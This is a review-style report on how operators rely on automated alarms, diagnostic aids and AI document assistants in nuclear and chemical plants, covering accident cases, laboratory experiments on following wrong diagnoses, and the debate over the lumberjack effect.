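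Two of the investigations describe some of the missing cases, in which operators made similar errors without causing an accident. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, a plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also interfered with the emergency water supply because the pressuriser level was rising. The reactor was at 9% power and someone closed the block valve after about twenty minutes, so there were no serious consequences. The President's Commission found that neither the manufacturer nor the regulator had told other plants what the operators should have done. At Texas City, most of the nineteen start-ups in the previous five years had departed from the written procedures, and high liquid levels in the tower were common, so the operators had learned from experience to regard a high level as harmless. Both examples suggest that such errors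 were more common than the accidents, but not how much more common.

These accidents also cannot show any effect of tone, because panel lights and level readings have none. The indications came without explanations or recommendations, so the accidents are about trust in instruments, and operators may or may not trust an AI adviser in the same way. The accidents are still relevant because an adviser depends on the same instruments. A language model connected to the Texas City transmitter could have written that the level was 78% and falling normally as the tower heated up. The operator would then have read his own explanation in a complete sentence, with no new evidence for it.

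### Assistants that search documents

Most AI assistants for which details are public come from the nuclear industry. Nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States had an offer to adopt AI in 2026, and most accepted, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The same article says that the two main products "don't go anywhere near power plant operations." They help staff find documents and prepare paperwork.

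One of the two is the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA), which the California company Atomic Canyon built with three industry bodies, the Nuclear Energy Institute, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. In August 2026 they opened it to every commercial nuclear plant among their members. World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026) describes the two tools available at launch. The Knowledge Assistant answers questions from regulations, industry guidance and technical reports. The Operating Experience Assistant finds records of similar past events and answers users' questions about them.

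NIVA uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. iGrow News' *Nuclear & Fusion Partnerships* (2026) reports that the Knowledge Assistant answers in plain language and cites its sources. The citations give users something to check, which the light at Three Mile Island did not, but the assistant may still have missed relevant passages.

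Procedures at Three Mile Island show how an assistant could mislead an operator while quoting a source accurately. One procedure gave a drain-pipe temperature of 200°F as the sign of an open relief valve. Under another, operators were to close the block valve when the pipe reached 130°F. Before the accident the pipe was often at about 198°F. An assistant that found only the first procedure could have left the operator with the impression that 198°F was acceptable. An operator who checked the cited page would have found the quotation correct, and would have had to search further to learn that the block valve should already have been closed.

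Atomic Canyon also sells Neutron, a system that connects its models to a single plant's procedures, maintenance history and engineering records. Pacific Gas and Electric, which owns the Diablo Canyon plant in California, announced its installation there in November 2024. *Nuclear Power for AI, AI for Nuclear Power*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that the utility aimed to cut the time for finding documents from hours to seconds. Faster searches may also mean less checking. An engineer who spends an hour looking through manuals for a pressure limit also sees which revision it comes from, what conditions apply and whether another manual disagrees, while one who gets the limit in seconds has to decide to look for those things.

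Nuclearn, the other main supplier, says it has more than 65 partners in the United States. Its products search records, help prepare regulatory documents and find how staff solved similar problems in the past. *Nuclearn Deploys Gamma2 AI to Revolutionize Nuclear Plant Operations* (Oxford, 2025) repeats a claim that the company's language model solved a long-standing problem with a feedwater pump at a Texas plant. If the claim is true, the model has already gone beyond retrieving documents to diagnosing a fault. However, engineers working on a long-standing problem have time to test a proposed answer, which an operator in an alarm flood would not have.

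### Assistants that diagnose faults or recommend actions

NIVA's developers plan to add a troubleshooting assistant. *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (Austin, 2026), an EPRI manager's presentation to a symposium held by the American nuclear regulator, describes its purpose as "AI-assisted plans for degraded components or system conditions." Such plans recommend actions, so the tool would be an adviser rather than a search engine. Austin's schedule placed the module in the second quarter of 2026, but by August it was still in development, with a pilot due later in the year. Neither the presentation nor the launch coverage specifies whether control-room operators or only engineers and maintenance planners would use it, or whether the plans would include any statement of uncertainty.

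Argonne National Laboratory, a research centre of the US Department of Energy, has tried a system closer to the control room. Its diagnostic program, PRO-AID, compares live measurements with the predictions of a model of a healthy plant. A mismatch indicates a fault, and the program calculates a probability for each fault that could explain it. Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* describes how a language model then explains the result to the operators and answers their questions. Software between PRO-AID and the language model puts the diagnosis into a fixed structure and restricts what the language model can write, which the developers say eliminates invented statements.

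An advantage of this division of labour is that the diagnosis comes from measurements and physics rather than from the language model's generalizations about what usually goes wrong. A program that works like PRO-AID might have caught the error at Texas City, where a falling level reading was inconsistent with an inflow far larger than the outflow. But restricting the language model does not help if the diagnosis is wrong, because the model will then explain the wrong fault clearly.

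An explanation can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose PRO-AID calculates a 60% probability that a reactor's cooling valve has stuck, and a 35% probability that the valve is fine and its position sensor has failed. The explanation "the cooling valve has stuck" would name the most probable fault, but the operator would not learn that there is about a one-in-three chance of a sensor fault, which requires a different response. The operator therefore benefits from PRO-AID's probabilities only if the explanation conveys them. Enlit World says that the language is easy to understand, but not whether the explanations include the probabilities.

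Argonne tested the system at a facility for components of sodium-cooled reactors. According to its engineers, the system diagnosed a faulty sensor and explained the fault to the operators. The engineers took this as a demonstration that it can be trusted to work in complex systems. One correct diagnosis is a reasonable first test, but it supports very little trust, because a system that was right only half the time would have an even chance of passing. The trial also could not detect overreliance, because the reported diagnosis was right.

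In October 2026 Nuclearn announced that it would work with GSE Solutions, which makes simulators for training nuclear operators. Halldale Group's *AI Comes to Nuclear Plant Operator Simulators* (2026) lists "AI-assisted operator decision support" among the features Nuclearn intends to build, but gives no date for it. The same agreement would give instructors AI tools for writing training scenarios and summarising trainees' performance. Operators might therefore get used to AI advice in training before they receive it at work. That could be useful if the scenarios include wrong advice, but if the AI is always right in training, trainees will learn that checking it is a waste of time.

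Refineries and chemical plants may be further behind. Amazu and colleagues wrote in 2024 that process plants hardly used systems that recommend decisions to operators, although such a system can take in far more information at once than a person can. The nuclear systems currently range from document search in routine use to operator support that exists only as a plan:

| System | Main function | Stage |
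|---|---|---|
| NIVA's two launch assistants | Search documents and past events, and answer questions about them | Available to member plants since August 2026 |
| Neutron at Diablo Canyon | Searches the plant's own documents | Installation announced in November 2024 |
| Nuclearn's current products | Search records and help with paperwork | In use at US plants |
| PRO-AID with a language model | Diagnoses faults and explains them | Tested at a research facility |
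| NIVA's troubleshooting assistant | Would draft plans for degraded equipment | In development in August 2026 |
| Nuclearn's operator support | Would support operators' decisions | Announced in October 2026 |

### Missing data on use and errors

Atomic Canyon described the launch of NIVA as a move "from pilot testing into everyday operational use." Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* says that the assistant will help "plant operators" make better-informed decisions, which can mean either the companies that run plants or the people at the controls. It seems more likely to mean the companies, since the tools available at launch search documents. Still, an answer about a procedure can affect what someone at the controls does, even if the assistant has no connection to the plant's instruments.

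The pilot lasted six months, which should have been long enough to learn a good deal about errors and checking, and its early users included Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors. The launch coverage in World Nuclear News and Axios quotes executives rather than operators, and gives no error rate or figure for how often users rejected an answer. Austin sensibly labels every screenshot in the presentation as unverified output, so the examples are not evidence of accuracy.

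Three figures from the pilot would be especially useful: the share of answers that were wrong or left out something important, how often users opened the cited documents, and how often they acted on a wrong answer. The developers could probably get the second from the system's ordinary logs, though it would be an imperfect measure of checking, because a user can open a document without reading it or already know what it contains. But if users opened nine in ten of the cited documents in the first month and two in ten in the sixth, the plants would know that checking had declined before an accident revealed it. They could then compare the decline with the error rate to see whether users had good reason to check less.

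## Laboratory experiments on alarms and automated diagnoses

Laboratory researchers decide in advance which alarms and diagnoses will be false, so they can count the mistakes and checks that the nuclear pilot projects did not report. Most of the experiments below come from one group of psychologists in Berlin, and the participants were students running simulated plants. The automation gave them a coloured light or a short written diagnosis, with no greeting, praise or encouragement, so the results show how people treat a neutral adviser.

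### How often an alarm is real

Whether an alarm deserves a response depends largely on its positive predictive value, the chance that it is real. Let *b* be the share of time intervals that contain a fault, *h* the share of faults that set off the alarm, and *f* the share of fault-free intervals in which the alarm sounds anyway. Real alarms then occur in a share *bh* of all intervals and false alarms in a share (1 − *b*)*f*, so

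positive predictive value = *bh* / (*bh* + (1 − *b*)*f*).

Suppose 1% of intervals contain a fault, and the alarm detects 95% of faults but also sounds in 5% of fault-free intervals. In 10,000 intervals, the alarm will sound for 95 of the 100 faults and in 495 of the 9,900 fault-free intervals. Only 95 of the 590 alarms, about 16%, are real, even though the alarm is correct in 95% of intervals.

Detecting more faults would hardly make the alarm more reliable, because the false alarms come from the huge number of intervals in which nothing is wrong. An alarm that caught every fault would still be right only 17% of the time. Halving the original alarm's false-alarm rate instead would make it right 28% of the time, and if faults were ten times as common, it would be right 68% of the time. A plant that reduces its faults therefore makes each alarm less likely to be right, unless it also improves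 the alarms. In this example, the probability that there is no fault when the alarm is silent is 99.95%, so silence is much better evidence than an alarm. The same calculation applies to an AI adviser that watches for rare faults and reports them unprompted.

### Ignoring and checking alarms

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, ran four experiments with a total of 256 students to see how people respond to alarms with different predictive values. The students played the operators of a chemical plant. They used subtraction to work out how much of each chemical to order. Meanwhile, containers of finished product went through an automatic quality check at about six a minute. A red light meant the check had found a defect, and the student had five seconds to send the container for rework or let it pass. Each correct order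 earned 1.5 points, and each correct decision about a container earned two. A wrong decision about a container lost two points. The points determined part of the student's pay.

The alarm always caught 80% of defective containers and also sounded for 40% of good ones. The researchers varied only the share of containers that were defective, from 5% to 81%. As a result, when the alarm sounded, it was right about 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the time, depending on which of five groups a participant was in. Everyone practised on a hundred containers, with a buzzer after each wrong decision, and then saw the alarm's true figures.

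The 56 students in the first experiment had no way to check an alarm. Many showed the cry-wolf effect, in which frequent false alarms lead people to ignore real ones too. By the second half of the session, students whose alarms were right 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them. Among the 35 students whose alarms were right half the time or less, 16 ignored at least nine alarms in ten, 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to nearly all. Among the 21 students whose alarms were right 70% or 90% of the time, 16 responded to nearly all.

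Ignoring the alarms was a sensible way to earn points. If 30% of alarms are real, a student who ignores them all makes the right decision 70% of the time, while one who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time. In a plant, however, missing a fault usually does far more harm than investigating a false alarm. With the 16% alarm in the example above, responding is worthwhile whenever a missed fault is more than about five times as bad as a wasted response. The experiment is good evidence that people adjust to an alarm's predictive value, but not that operators would ignore an alarm that might be the only warning of an explosion.

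In *Is Operators' Compliance with Alarm Systems a Product of Rational Consideration?*, Wiczorek and Manzey examined the role of trust, apparently in the same 56 students. The students' estimates of how often the alarms were right predicted how often they responded (a correlation of 0.65), and their trust ratings did not explain this link. Trust was lowest for alarms that were right half the time, lower even than for alarms that were nearly always wrong, so the ratings may have measured how predictable an alarm was. Students who could not check an alarm against another reading had little else on which to base their trust.

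In the second experiment, 80 students could check an alarm by opening an image of the container, which always showed whether there was a defect. Each check took about eight seconds, during which they could not order chemicals. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Checking was the most common response even when nine alarms in ten were false. Of the 32 students in the two groups with the least reliable alarms, only two ignored more than half of their alarms in the second half of the session.

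The students made more mistakes when the alarms were more reliable. Their decisions were right 98% of the time when 10% of alarms were real, but 82% of the time when 70% were real, because they checked the less reliable alarms and often acted on the more reliable ones without checking. This suggests that an AI adviser creates the opportunity for commission errors by being right most of the time.

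The students also checked more than the points justified. They could earn roughly one point in eight seconds of ordering. A correct decision gained two points and a mistake lost two, so a check that prevented a mistake was worth four. When 10% of alarms were real, checking an alarm instead of ignoring it prevented a mistake one time in ten. That gained 0.4 points on average, less than the students lost by interrupting their ordering. When 90% were real, checking instead of simply responding also gained 0.4 points, but students mostly responded without checking. They seem to have minded letting a defective container through more than reworking a good one. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may generally find it more acceptable to make a mistake by following an automated cue than by ignoring it. If so, an operator who doubts an adviser's recommendation may still find it easier to follow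 than to reject.

The other two experiments, with 60 students each, made checking harder in different ways. In one, students had to open a second reading, so a check took longer, about 14 seconds. By the same calculation, a check now lost students about two points and would at best have made up for that loss. Students checked slightly less, but the pattern hardly changed.

Extra work had a larger effect. When students also had to replace coolant by opening and closing valves in a fixed order, checking remained the most common response only to alarms that were right 30% or 50% of the time. They no longer checked most alarms that were right 70% of the time. When alarms were right 10% of the time, three of the twelve students ignored more than nine in ten, so the cry-wolf effect had partly returned. Students also relied more on the green light. When it was wrong 7% of the time, they checked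 about 40% of green lights in the second experiment but only about 9% with the extra task. An operator in an alarm flood has many more than three tasks, and so may not use a check even if it is quick and reliable.

In *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, Wiczorek and Meyer varied how they described a task to 72 students. The students saw blurry pictures of nine digits for one second each and had to say whether each picture contained a 3. An automated cue suggested an answer, and students could look again for a small penalty. The researchers told half the students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting tissue with a decision aid. The pictures and payments were the same, but students looked again more often when they thought they were screening for cancer, mainly among those whose cues produced many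 false alarms.

Presentation can therefore change how people check automation even when its accuracy and the payment for a mistake stay the same. However, the researchers changed the colours and labels of the cues along with the description, and they varied the apparent danger of the task rather than the friendliness of the machine. A cheerful message might make an upset seem less dangerous, but the experiment did not include one.

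### Alarms that show how likely a fault is

An ordinary alarm gives the same signal whether the evidence of a fault is weak or strong. A likelihood alarm has several grades, such as yellow for a possible fault and red for a probable one. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk gave each of 44 students one of three alarms in the container task. The students had no means of checking whether the alarm was right. Thirty per cent of the containers were defective. All three alarms had the same underlying sensitivity and gave 68 warnings per hundred containers, but divided them into one, two or three grades.

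| Alarm | Signal | Warnings | Share that were real | Warnings acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One grade | Red | 68 | 43% | 38 |
| Two grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Yellow | 52 | 29% | 12 |
| Three grades | Red | 16 | 88% | 16 |
| | Amber | 18 | 50% | 12 |
| | Yellow | 34 | 18% | 1 |

Students made fewer wrong decisions with two grades than with one, and fewer still with three, because they reworked fewer good containers. The number of defective containers they let through did not differ significantly between the alarms, though the figures in the table suggest that it may have fallen a little. If students chose at random among warnings of the same colour, they would have missed about 13 defects with one grade, 12 with two and 9 with three. An experiment with 44 people could easily fail to detect a drop of that size.

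Grading moved the cry-wolf effect to the yellow warnings, where ignoring a warning was more often correct. Students ignored 33 of the 34 yellow warnings in the three-grade version, although about six were real. Wiczorek and colleagues point out that the students may have treated yellow as green and acted on the rest. If so, an ordinary alarm with a stricter threshold might have worked just as well.

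These grades were useful because they were accurate. Red warnings were about five times as likely to be real as the lowest yellow ones, and the students had practised with the warnings and seen the true figures. A language model can express graded confidence in sentences instead of colours (a later section covers experiments on this), but its hedges also need to match how often it is right.

### A simulated process with faulty advice

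A red light signals a problem but leaves the operator to find the cause. To study wrong automated diagnoses, the Berlin group used AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. The simulated system automatically regulates oxygen, cabin pressure (by supplying nitrogen), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity, and the participant intervenes when something breaks. The faults include blocked, leaking and stuck valves and defective sensors. To simulate an operator's other work, the participant also has to record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears at unpredictable times.

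Readings stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and they disappear after ten seconds. The computer records each click, so the researchers know which tank levels, flow rates and trend graphs someone opened before acting. Few real control rooms could provide such a complete record of what operators check.

One of the group's wrong diagnoses concerned the nitrogen supply. In a case like this, a red light comes on, a timer starts and the aid displays the name of a fault. If the aid were right, nitrogen would be flowing at its standard rate, but the participant clicks on the flow meter and finds that the flow is much lower. Similar faults can share some symptoms, so the participant may also have to compare the flow with a tank level or a trend graph. Two to four readings are enough to confirm or reject most diagnoses. For the hardest faults, the participant also has to operate part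 of the system by hand and see how it responds.

A participant who rejects the diagnosis chooses a different repair from a menu. The simulated repair takes a minute, during which the participant controls the affected gas by hand. If the repair is wrong, the fault remains and the participant has to keep controlling the gas by hand until the right repair is complete.

### How many people followed a wrong diagnosis

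Two studies that Elin Bahner and colleagues published in 2008 found very different rates of following a wrong automated diagnosis. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students and warned them that the diagnostic aid could fail. They excluded one student who did not follow the instructions. In a 100-minute session, the aid failed to report two of 14 faults and gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one. Of the remaining 23 students, 74% followed the wrong diagnosis (later papers give 75%). In the other study, which also had 24 participants, 21% followed a wrong diagnosis.

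Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested whether it mattered how much a decision aid did. They trained 56 engineering students in one session of four and a half hours, tested their knowledge of the faults, and assigned them to four groups of 14. One group had no aid. The second received a diagnosis, the third a diagnosis with a list of recommended actions, and the fourth an aid that also carried out the actions once the student had confirmed them. Over three 40-minute blocks, the aid correctly diagnosed 18 faults. It then misdiagnosed the nineteenth.

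When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, six of the 14 students who received only a diagnosis followed it, as did seven of those who also received recommended actions and five of those whose aid carried out the actions. Without an aid, 13 of 14 students diagnosed the same fault correctly. People with this training could therefore find the fault on their own, and the wrong diagnosis made many of them miss it.

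The three kinds of aid did not differ significantly, but with groups of 14, the experiment could detect only very large differences. Manzey and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which pilots dealt with ice on an aircraft. Wrong information about the location of the ice worsened their decisions, and an aid that also recommended a response worsened them more. Recommending an action might therefore be riskier than giving a diagnosis alone, but the AutoCAMS results do not confirm this.

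For their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues recruited 88 more engineering students and used only the aid that carried out the repair. Some students saw five correct diagnoses before the final, wrong one, and others saw twenty. Half of each group had also seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, adds that students had to pass a 45-minute skills test before taking part. The table gives the results for all four AutoCAMS experiments.

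| Experiment | People who received the wrong diagnosis | Share who followed it |
|---|---|---|
| Other 2008 study | 24 | 21% |
| Bahner and colleagues | 23 | 74% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 1, all three aids | 42 | 43% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2, no earlier wrong diagnosis | 44 | 20% |
| Manzey and colleagues, experiment 2, one earlier wrong diagnosis | 44 | 5% |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two 2008 studies, even with so few participants. The 95% confidence intervals are about 9% to 40% for the lower figure and about 54% to 87% for the higher one. However, each percentage comes from a single wrong diagnosis at the end of a session, and some wrong diagnoses must be easier to spot than others, so the unsafe acceptance rate depends partly on which fault the researchers chose. An experiment on an adviser's tone would need to include several wrong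 diagnoses and present each one in every tone.

The aids were still useful. In the 2012 experiment with 56 students, those with an aid diagnosed nearly 100% of faults correctly when it was right, compared with about 91% for those without one. When the aid was wrong, they diagnosed 57% correctly, compared with 93% for those without one. On these figures, students with an aid would make more correct diagnoses overall as long as it was wrong less than about one time in five. This assumes that people would react to the aid's later mistakes as they did to its first, which they probably would not. It also assumes that every misdiagnosis is equally serious, but in a plant one wrong action might do more harm than many correct diagnoses prevent.

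### Not checking, discounting and failing to notice

In about 80% of the errors that Bahner and colleagues observed, students followed a wrong diagnosis because they had not opened the readings that contradicted it. The students who made this error had opened 49% of the relevant readings for the earlier, correctly diagnosed faults, compared with 89% for those who avoided it. How thoroughly students checked readings while the aid was reliable therefore gave some indication of whether they would follow a wrong diagnosis.

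Incomplete checking explains less in the later experiments. In the 2012 experiment, the 42 students with an aid opened about 93% of the readings needed to confirm a diagnosis. As the session went on, they stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, which saved time without reducing accuracy. They checked less thoroughly when the fault was complicated, especially if the aid would also carry out the repair. Students with that kind of aid tended to open the readings but skip the tests that required them to operate the system by hand.

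Yet 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Students who discovered the mistake spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because something did not fit, while those who followed the wrong diagnosis spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues concluded that the students who followed it had looked at the numbers without taking them in. If they had understood the readings but trusted the aid more, they would probably have slowed down too.

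The experiment with 88 students tested this explanation by stopping the simulation as soon as a student had accepted or rejected the final diagnosis. The student then had to report which readings they had opened and what these had shown. Eleven students had followed the wrong diagnosis:

- Six had not opened all the necessary readings.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen.
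- One had opened them all, could report the contradiction and followed the diagnosis anyway, without giving a clear reason.

Of the four who could not correctly report the readings, three said that the nitrogen flow had been at its standard rate. It had been much lower, but the wrong diagnosis implied the standard rate. Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the readings they had checked.

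The three students may not have misperceived the flow. They answered after they had accepted the diagnosis, so they may have seen a low number, given it little thought and later reconstructed what it should have been. Eye-tracking would not settle this, since someone can look directly at a number without processing it. In either case, the contradictory reading was on the screen and did not affect their decision.

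This means that a plant's record of opened screens overstates how well operators check them. The same applies to records of opened citations in the nuclear document assistants. An adviser's tone is also harder to study, because a friendly or confident message might make people pay less attention to readings without changing how many they open. An experiment would have to test what participants noticed as well as record where they clicked.

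### Letting trainees see the aid fail

All these students had heard that the aid could be wrong. The warning alone did not prevent every error, but students who had also seen the aid fail made fewer. In the experiment with 88 students, nine of the 44 who had never seen a wrong diagnosis followed the final one, which was wrong, compared with two of the 44 who had seen a wrong diagnosis at the start. The difference is statistically significant but is based on only eleven errors. Whether students had seen five or twenty correct diagnoses made no significant difference.

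The early failure affected checking for longer than it affected trust. Trust fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis and took about twenty correct ones to recover. By then, students who had seen the failure were still opening 97% of the necessary readings, compared with 92% for the others, and the researchers detected no extra time spent checking. A plant that used a trust questionnaire to decide when operators needed refresher training could therefore be misled, because operators might trust an adviser again and still check it carefully.

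Seeing an aid fail seems to help people only with the kind of failure they have seen. During training, Bahner and colleagues let half their students experience two faults that the aid did not report. In the main session, 18% of these students missed the first unreported fault, compared with 80% of those who had only heard that failures were possible. But the training made no difference to how thoroughly they checked diagnoses or to how many followed the wrong one. In an earlier experiment by the group, students who had seen wrong diagnoses checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely when no fault was showing.

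A failure during the main session had much the same effect as one in training. Only 22% of the students without the special training missed the second unreported fault, close to the 18% among the others. The first failure is therefore the most dangerous, and training can make it happen in a simulator, where it does no harm. Before using an AI adviser, an operator would need to see it give a wrong diagnosis, fail to report a fault and agree with a mistaken suggestion, which language models also do.

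These results qualify the conclusion of Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that training cannot prevent automation bias. Within a session of at most two hours, seeing the aid fail reduced errors but did not eliminate them. It is unclear whether the effect would last until an operator's next training day, perhaps a year later.

### Students, short practice and frequent faults

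The AutoCAMS experiments show that people can make many commission errors even with a neutral adviser. Participants knew the system, had been warned and could reach the contradictory readings with a few clicks, yet between a fifth and three-quarters of them followed the first wrong diagnosis they received. Removing friendly phrases from an AI adviser would therefore not bring the unsafe acceptance rate close to zero. Researchers also need to know how many people make errors with a neutral adviser before they can attribute errors with a warm one to its warmth. If 74% already follow a neutral adviser's mistake, a warm version has little room to increase that rate.

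The percentages themselves should not be applied to a plant. Engineering students may resemble trainee operators, but a few hours of practice is very different from years in one control room. An experienced operator might recognise at once that a flow reading is wrong, but might also have made the same check so many times that they no longer give it much attention. The simulator studies in the next section address whether such results hold for professionals.

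Faults in the AutoCAMS experiments were far more frequent than in a normal plant. In the first 2012 experiment, one occurred about every seven minutes, which kept the students in practice, and the aid was wrong on one diagnosis in 19. A good adviser might go months without a mistake. *Operators' Adaptation to Imperfect Automation* (Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey, 2014) describes an experiment by Bailey and Scerbo in which an automated monitor caught 87%, 98% or 99.7% of failures on simulated aircraft displays. The more reliable the monitor was, the less people watched the displays and the worse they were at detecting the failures it missed. Three sessions of about 100 minutes each did not correct this. The AutoCAMS experiments may therefore underestimate how often operators would follow a very reliable adviser's rare mistake.

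Less reliable automation can keep people more alert, but it can also hurt their performance. Onnasch and colleagues gave students in a flight simulation alarms that caught between 69% and 94% of faults. Every group with an alarm did better at the monitoring task than students without one, and the most reliable alarm gave the best results. The least reliable alarm required more attention, and its users did worse on another task. Making an adviser less reliable would therefore be a poor way to get operators to check it.

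The consequences of a mistake were also much smaller than in a plant. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair wasted a minute or so. The aid was wrong one time in 19, so a perfect check would have saved about three seconds per diagnosis on average, probably less than it took to open and compare several readings. By the rule for calibrated deference, a student who cared only about time could reasonably have skipped the check. Most checked anyway, perhaps because the researchers had told them to. Operators have much stronger reasons to check, but checking can also take more than the few clicks a student needed. An operator who doubts a level reading may have to send someone to the tank, or may find, as at Texas City, that there is no other working gauge.

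## Simulator studies and trials with industrial staff

The students in the AutoCAMS experiments worked alone after a few hours of training, and many followed the first wrong diagnosis they received. Licensed operators have years of practice, written procedures and colleagues watching the same plant, so they may catch mistakes that students miss. Researchers have tested licensed crews in full-scope simulators, which model the whole plant, at the Halden laboratory in Norway and elsewhere. One of these experiments started a long dispute about whether laboratory findings apply to control rooms, although its automation never gave the crews wrong advice.

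### The lumberjack effect in a nuclear simulator

An automated system can collect information, analyse it, recommend a decision or carry the decision out. The more of this work it does, especially the later steps, the higher its degree of automation. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 studies that compared different degrees of automation. With more automation, people performed better and had a lower workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, people with more automation did worse. They also had less situation awareness, or knowledge of what is happening in the system they supervise. The researchers called this trade-off the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

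An adviser that recommends opening a bypass valve has a higher degree of automation than one that only reports a stuck valve. If the lumberjack effect holds in control rooms, the recommendation would usually help but would make the adviser's rare mistakes more harmful. The AutoCAMS experiment that compared three kinds of aid found no significant difference between them, but its groups were small. Few of the 18 studies involved real operators doing complex work.

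Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the prediction with licensed nuclear operators. Eight crews of three each used four versions of a computerised procedure system, one manual and three with increasing automation, to test a plant's pressure relief system. The data seem to be the same data that Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) date to 2002 in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, so the automation was far simpler than a language model.

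The test took about half an hour. The crew opened and closed sixteen pilot valves, which operate the relief valves, and checked that each relief valve had closed. One pilot valve failed and left its relief valve stuck open, much as at Three Mile Island. The automated procedure could not continue, because the plant did not meet the conditions for the next step. The right response was to close a block valve. Another disturbance and then a reactor shutdown brought the relief system back into use, so the crew had to deal with the same fault while other problems built up. Every crew went through four variants, each with a different faulty valve. Even so, crews differed widely in how soon they thought of the block valve, and some failed to solve the scenario.

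The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload, response times or how well the crews handled the failure. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

An earlier experiment with automated procedures gave a similar result. Participants carried out routine work more efficiently with more automation, but Jamieson and Skraaning found no effect on their workload, situation awareness or handling of failures. This is limited evidence, because the reported statistics imply only six participants, who worked individually and did not have to use the procedure system. The 2018 slides describe the participants as licensed operators in one place and as mostly engineers in another.

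### Objections to the experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. Two of the four, Onnasch and Manzey, had also worked on the AutoCAMS experiments. The reply's most important objection is that the simulator study tested a fault in the plant, a stuck relief valve, while the procedure system worked as intended. The lumberjack effect concerns failures of the automation itself, such as a procedure system that suggests a wrong step or does not report a critical state. An aid that works properly might well improve a crew's response to a plant fault.

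The crews in this experiment had to find a fault using a procedure system that had visibly got stuck halfway, which gave them a reason to look for a problem. They never had to reject something the system had told them, as a crew would have to if an AI adviser wrongly reported that a relief valve was closed and so gave them a reason to stop looking.

Wickens and colleagues also object to how the study measured situation awareness. After each scenario, the operators rated how important various process measurements had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with experts' ratings. But an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. The operators at Three Mile Island could have given the relief valve the highest rating while wrongly believing that it was shut. The researchers answer that the operators had dealt with the faulty valve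 throughout the scenario and did not have to recall an isolated event. That makes the ratings a more credible measure of how well the operators understood the fault, but not of what they believed about the valve at any given moment.

The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could test only half of the trade-off. If the more automated procedures did not make routine work easier, there is less reason to expect worse performance when something fails.

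The operators' opinions were less favourable to automation than their performance was. At higher degrees of automation, they reported worse cooperation with the system and more difficulty staying involved in the task. Wickens and colleagues think these ratings deserve more weight because they address the lumberjack effect most directly. Jamieson and Skraaning suggest that the operators may simply have disliked an unfamiliar system. Both explanations are plausible. The ratings cannot show what the crews would have done with a wrong recommendation, since trust ratings did not match actual checking in the AutoCAMS experiments.

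The remaining objection is that eight crews may be too few. If more automation delayed the closing of the block valve by an average of 30 seconds, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds between crews, an experiment with eight crews would detect the effect only about 23% of the time. Jamieson and Skraaning's response, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), adds data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments. The degree of automation again had no significant effect on response time (*p* = 0.78) or task performance (*p* = 0.70), and the researchers put the statistical power of this analysis at 94%. This makes a large effect unlikely, although power is calculated for an effect of a particular size.

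The experiment with nuclear crews provides almost no evidence about how automation affects a crew that does not expect a failure, and more data of the same kind would not change that. In the AutoCAMS experiments, the first failure was the most dangerous. But each nuclear crew met a stuck relief valve in four scenarios, so if the order was evenly balanced, only two crews met their first stuck valve at each degree of automation.

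### Where the dispute stands

The argument resumed in 2024, when Skraaning and Jamieson's *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* appeared in a journal special issue, followed by fifteen commentaries. Skraaning and Jamieson argue that researchers have defined automation failure too narrowly, and use three aviation events as examples. Automation can work exactly as designed and still cause trouble because a sensor feeds it false data or because two automatic systems work against each other. Under this wider definition, a stuck valve that halts an automated procedure is also an automation failure. Even a critic who rejected most of the 2020 experiment accepted that the automation failure in it was realistic.

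The wider definition makes sense for control rooms, as the false level reading at Texas City shows. Whether the stuck valve counts as an automation failure is partly a question of terminology, but either way the procedure system gave the crews no false information.

Critics of the 2020 results repeated that the sample was small and that a questionnaire after the scenario could not capture what operators knew during it. The researchers defended both choices. There was more agreement about laboratory experiments, in which automation usually fails at random and for no apparent reason. None of the fifteen commentaries claimed that this represents real work. Operators often know when a system is unreliable, for example that a level gauge reads badly during start-up, and experiments with random failures give them no chance to use that knowledge.

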